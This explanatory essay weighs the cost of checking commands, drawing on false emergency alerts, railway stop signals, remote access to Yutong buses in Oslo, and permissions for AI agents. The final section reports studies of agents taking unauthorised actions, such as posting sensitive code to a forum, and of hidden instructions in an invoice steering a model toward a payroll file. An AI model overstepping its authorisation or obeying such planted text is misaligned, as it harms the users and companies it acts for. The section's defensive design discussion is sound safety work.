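This example uses invented values: *p* = 0.99, *B* = 100, *H* = 500, *c* = 0.9, *f* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.5. On average, the check prevents a loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 500 = 4.5 and causes a loss of 0.99 × (1 + 0.495*t*), or about 0.99 + 0.49*t*. The check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 7 seconds, which is enough time for software to compare two sensors but not for a phone call. Changing just one of the values can change this time limit greatly.

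| Value changed | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 7 seconds |
| *p* = 0.9 | 99 seconds |
| *p* = 0.999 | No check pays |
| *H* = 5,000 | 90 seconds |
| *H* = 100 | No check pays |
| *f* = 0.05 | No check pays |

If 999 commands in 1,000 are right, the recipient should obey at once, because even an instant check would do more harm by blocking right commands than it would prevent by stopping false ones. If only nine in ten are right, or if a false command would do ten times the harm, a check that takes about a minute and a half is worthwhile. The share of right commands that a check blocks matters as much as its speed. With the original values, a check that blocks more than about 4.5 per cent of right commands isn't worthwhile, however fast it is.

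Slow review suits commands that lose little when delayed. If a debt notice had the original values but lost only 0.01 for each day of delay, a check could take almost a year and still be worth doing.

The rule compares checking a command with obeying it at once, but a recipient can also ignore it. With *p* = 0.99 and *B* = 100, ignoring every command is better than obeying them all unchecked if *H* exceeds 9,900. A recipient should not act on unchecked commands from a channel that can do that much harm.

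Real values are harder to obtain. The loss from delay rarely grows at a steady rate, since a train that brakes a second late may still stop just short of an obstacle or may hit it. An attacker can also change *p*. Removing checks from a channel because its commands have nearly always been right makes it a more attractive target, and its past record is then a poor guide to whether the next command is right.

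### Limits that cost almost no time

Limiting what an account can do reduces the harm from a false command. An alerting system can limit an account by area (one county), by action (flood warnings but not evacuation orders) and by recipient (phones but not the controls of a dam). An official whose duties cover a tenth of a state doesn't need to be able to alert the rest. If the harm is proportional to the number of people reached, limiting the account to that tenth could reduce *H* from 5,000 to 500, and the longest check worth making would fall from 90 seconds to 7.

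Scope limits are most likely to get in the way during a large emergency. A wildfire may cross into one county while the only official awake is in the other. Neighbouring counties can agree in advance to act for each other, but each agreement increases what a thief could do with one stolen password. Brazil's false alerts suggest that the software has to enforce these limits.

An expiry time prevents an old command from taking effect after circumstances have changed. In 2018 the FCC told broadcasters to set their equipment to reject alerts with expiry times outside specified limits, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. But somebody has to renew a command that is still needed. If a hurricane leaves the originator unable to do so, a valid evacuation order could lapse while the danger remains.

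A rate limit caps how many commands an account can send in a given period. It helps most against an intruder who wants to do as much as possible before anyone notices. Brazil's attacker sent eight alerts within about ten minutes of the shutdown, and a limit of one every five minutes would have allowed three at most. But a forecaster may need to warn a dozen towns just as quickly, so legitimate storm warnings can look like an attack. Setting a separate limit for each area, or letting a second official lift the limit, would reduce this problem. Rate limits would not stop a single alert that reaches everyone, as Hawaii's did.

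### A second person or a second source

Under two-person release, one person prepares a command and another must approve it before it goes out. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank where a case handler can request a compensation payment but only a reviewer can approve it. A single mistake, stolen password or dishonest employee is then not enough to move the money.

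Approval takes time, and sometimes nobody is there to give it. If each officer is available 95 per cent of the time, a rule that requires two particular officers works only about 90 per cent of the time. If any two of three officers can release a command, the figure rises to 99.3 per cent, which is better than relying on one officer. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, but a flood that closes the roads could keep all three away.

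A second person who sees the same faulty data may well make the same mistake, so catching errors of fact takes a second source of data. But requiring both sources to agree can also block correct commands. Suppose a flood warning goes out only when two river gauges show high water, and the second gauge misses one flood in 20. The check would block 5 per cent of correct warnings, which is too many to be worthwhile with the values in the first example.

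It may be better to hold a warning only when a second source contradicts it, for example when a working second gauge shows low water. If that gauge gives no reading, the warning still goes out. This blocks fewer correct warnings, but it doesn't protect against a false one when the second gauge is broken.

### Corrections, logs and drills

A prepared correction limits the harm when a false command gets past every check. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both Hawaii's false missile alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. If the harm had built up steadily, correcting the alert after five minutes would have avoided 87 per cent of it. Much of the harm probably came in the first few minutes, so the correction would have avoided less than that, although McGinnis testified that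 the delay made the panic worse.

An agency can write the correction in advance and let its own duty officers send it to everyone who received the alert. But a correction can also be false, and a forged all-clear during a real flood could send people back into the water. To reduce this risk, software can tie each correction to one earlier alert so that it can't cancel anything else, and the agency can require as many approvals for a correction as for an alert.

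Fast correction can partly replace a slow check because it reduces *H*. It works for an alert that sends people to a basement, but not for an interceptor that a Patriot battery has already fired.

Logs help an agency find out who sent a false command and estimate how often its commands are right. If it has logged 2,000 commands and careful review finds none of them false, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.15 per cent are false under similar conditions. Someone has to review the commands, and the log has to be stored where the originator can't edit it. After the false alert in Hawaii, the FCC also required broadcasters to notify it within 24 hours of learning that they had sent a false alert, which gives investigators evidence besides the originator's own records.

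Drills show how long a check or correction takes under pressure, which people tend to underestimate when they write a procedure. But drills also take staff time and can cause the error they are meant to prevent, as Hawaii's did. An agency should also rehearse the correction, because if a drill ends when the alert goes out, staff will have to improvise when an alert is false.

The recipient also needs a safe default, a fixed response for when the channel fails. A siren that loses contact with the county can rely on its own water sensor. An AI agent that can't reach the person who approves payments should not make the payment. Both defaults have drawbacks, since the siren may sound falsely and a legitimate bill may go unpaid. An attacker who can jam the channel can also trigger the default, so designers should choose one that does little damage.

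### Should "stop" need less proof than "act"?

Railways let a weak signal stop a train because a needless stop usually does far less harm than a missed one. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a correct stop prevents a crash that would do 999 units. As with flood warnings, the train should then stop whenever the chance that the signal is right exceeds 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1 per cent.

The case is weaker if the same signal stops 100 trains when only one is in danger. A false stop now does 100 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 100/(100 + 999), or about 9 per cent. That is still low, but if anyone can imitate the signal with cheap equipment, the chance that it is genuine may fall below the threshold during a wave of forgeries like the one in Poland. Repeated false stops also teach staff to restart quickly without looking for the cause.

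Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and an AI agent halted halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems. Stopping a city's buses could lead to deaths during an evacuation, even though it would only be a nuisance on an ordinary morning. A stop command should therefore put the recipient in a condition that is safe for a while, which may not mean halting immediately. For example, General Motors' OnStar service can slow a stolen car to idling speed while leaving the brakes and steering working, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*.

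Railways and other operators could let one person on the spot stop a single machine immediately, with little proof, and require more proof before a stop spreads to a whole fleet. Restarting should require more proof than stopping, because a false "all clear" puts the machine back in danger. For the same reason, a machine should not restart just because a stop command has expired. If a track worker is still on the line when that happens, the train should stay where it is until somebody authorises it to move.

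Giving many people the power to stop a system makes a timely stop more likely, but also makes false stops more common. If each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of sending a false stop in a year, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. That risk is tolerable if each person can stop only one train, but much less so if any of them can stop every train.

### Who can stop a bus in Oslo?

A vehicle's operator may not realize that someone else can stop it. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian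 SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. The connection gave access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

Nobody could drive either bus from a distance. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) criticises a German outlet for reporting that the investigation had shown 850 buses could be "remotely controlled" from China. Ruter's test found a route to the controls, but Ruter did not report an actual shutdown, so the test didn't establish what a stop command would do. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, Yutong has called remote intervention technically impossible. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reports that Yutong has also said nobody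 can access vehicle data without the customer's authorisation, but this doesn't settle who can send a command.

Yutong may not be the only one able to reach the buses. Experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that serves Yutong and other companies. The provider has fixed them, but an intruder in such a platform might have been able to reach the buses too. Ruter itself could cut off all outside access to a bus by removing its SIM card. A driver could do little if the battery system had shut down.

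By June 2026 Ruter could monitor and delay signals before they reached a bus, according to its *How we work with preparedness and security*. The decision rule favours this because most updates, other than urgent security fixes, can wait hours or even days with little harm. It is less clear how many harmful updates an inspection would catch. Norway's transport ministry says in Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) that weaknesses in vehicle software are hard to find, and it relays a warning from the national security authority about hidden back doors that someone could use later.

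Operators also need an accurate list of a vehicle's connections. Ruter said in 2025 that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, but wrote in 2026 that cameras fitted afterwards do send images over the internet, though only to the bus operators.

Some bus companies in the Helsinki region have disconnected their Yutong buses altogether. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* quotes the region's head of transport services, Johanna Wallin, as saying that this disables remote diagnostics and may affect warranty repairs. Singapore's Ministry of Transport describes a compromise in which authorised staff update buses by cable at the depot after the transport authority has verified the change. Britain's transport secretary told Parliament that Yutong buses there also receive their updates in workshops, according to Beyond the Vote's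 *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Requiring a depot visit makes it much harder to disable a whole fleet at once, but it also means that repairing a fleet takes longer.

Both countries apply UN rules that require manufacturers to make updates secure and traceable. These rules protect mainly against outsiders, not against a manufacturer that misuses its own channel.

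The Danish transport company Movia commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses, so its assessment is much weaker evidence about what a manufacturer can do than Ruter's test. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia now plans to tighten security and wants clearer contract terms on remote access. Such terms can establish who may send a command, but they can't stop a command from getting through.

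Norway's ministry considers a direct Chinese cyberattack on Chinese-made vehicles unlikely, and says the weaknesses affect modern buses in general. It worries more about dependence on a few suppliers. Without new measures, it expects buses from countries that have no security cooperation with Norway to make up about 60 per cent of the fleet by 2033. It proposes advising counties to buy from several manufacturers and countries.

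Splitting a bus fleet among several manufacturers works like a limit on scope. Suppose each manufacturer's channel has a 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year. If one manufacturer supplies 60 per cent of the buses, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing that entire 60 per cent. If three manufacturers supply 20 per cent each, the chance of losing some buses rises to about 3 per cent, but the chance of losing the full 60 per cent falls to one in a million. The average loss is the same in both cases. Much of the benefit disappears if the three manufacturers share an update platform.

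Diversity also costs money. Movia estimated in 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year. The Norwegian ministry suggests letting counties depart from the zero-emission rule for city buses where security requires it, but acknowledges that a diesel bus from the same manufacturer could have the same weakness.

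### Limits on AI agents

AI agents often have more access than their task requires, and they don't reliably keep to the task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave agents 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In one, a user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, but the agent also posted a reply there containing sensitive code. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort. The agent did something its user had not authorised in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs.

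The paper overstates its findings when it concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. The researchers built the tasks around known failures and added pressures that might cause new ones, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as with high (19.1 per cent). In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6 per cent), so filtering out hostile text would leave much of the problem.

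Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. A company can instead enforce permissions outside the model. When a model tries to send an email, it only produces a request. A separate program checks the request against a list of permitted tools, recipients and amounts that the model can't change, then carries it out or refuses. A line hidden in an invoice might lead the model to request the payroll file, but the program will refuse if the file isn't on the list. The program can't judge the purpose of a request, so an agent with permission to email suppliers can still send one of them the wrong document. A list strict enough to prevent this may also block useful work.

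When one agent delegates to another, it can pass on a credential that grants no more than its own. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay any of 20 suppliers up to £500 until 5 p.m. It asks the payment system for a credential that lets a helper pay one supplier up to £50 until 2 p.m. If it asked for a £5,000 limit, the system would refuse or reduce the amount to £500. The system applies the same rule if the helper delegates again, so no agent can pass on more permission than it has, whatever the agents tell each other.

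Limiting each helper's spending doesn't limit the total. Ten helpers with separate £500 credentials could spend £5,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit. To cap the total, the payment system has to deduct all their spending from one shared budget. It also has to cancel the helpers' credentials when it cancels the purchasing agent's, or the helpers will be able to keep spending after the company thinks it has stopped them.

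For actions that an agent can't undo, a company can require confirmation by a separate route. For a payment, for example, the payment system sends the amount and the recipient's name to a manager's phone, where the manager approves it. The agent can't write or answer that message, so a forged note of permission in its instructions has no effect. The manager still has to know whether the payment is right.

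Some evidence suggests that asking the user helps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The agents chose when to ask, so more cautious behaviour or easier tasks could explain part of the gap. The simulated user also always answered and always refused unauthorised actions, whereas a real manager may be asleep, or may approve a request without reading it after handling dozens that day.

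Chen and colleagues examined how much joint agreement three coding agents require in practice. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading stored passwords, and worked out the smallest group of parties that could bring about each one. A party could be the user, the agent or a second model that reviews requests. In the two more cautious modes of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes required both the agent and a reviewer. Its "Full Access" mode made only two more outcomes possible, but it let the agent bring about all 599 alone, including the 279 that had required a reviewer.

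A mode's name can therefore be a poor guide to its limits. OpenCode's planning mode, which sounds more restrictive than its building mode, allowed the same 537 outcomes, all without a second party. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, planning mode reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. The default mode required the user to confirm 473 of the 552, which protects the user in theory but might produce so many requests that people stop reading them. The most permissive mode required confirmation for only seven.

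Adding agents does not necessarily add a safeguard. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a new agent whose approval is required and one that receives the same powers as the first. An agent with the same powers gives a company another way to carry out an action, but nobody extra who can refuse it. These figures count parties without measuring their judgement, so a second model whose approval is required counts as a full reviewer even if it would make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.
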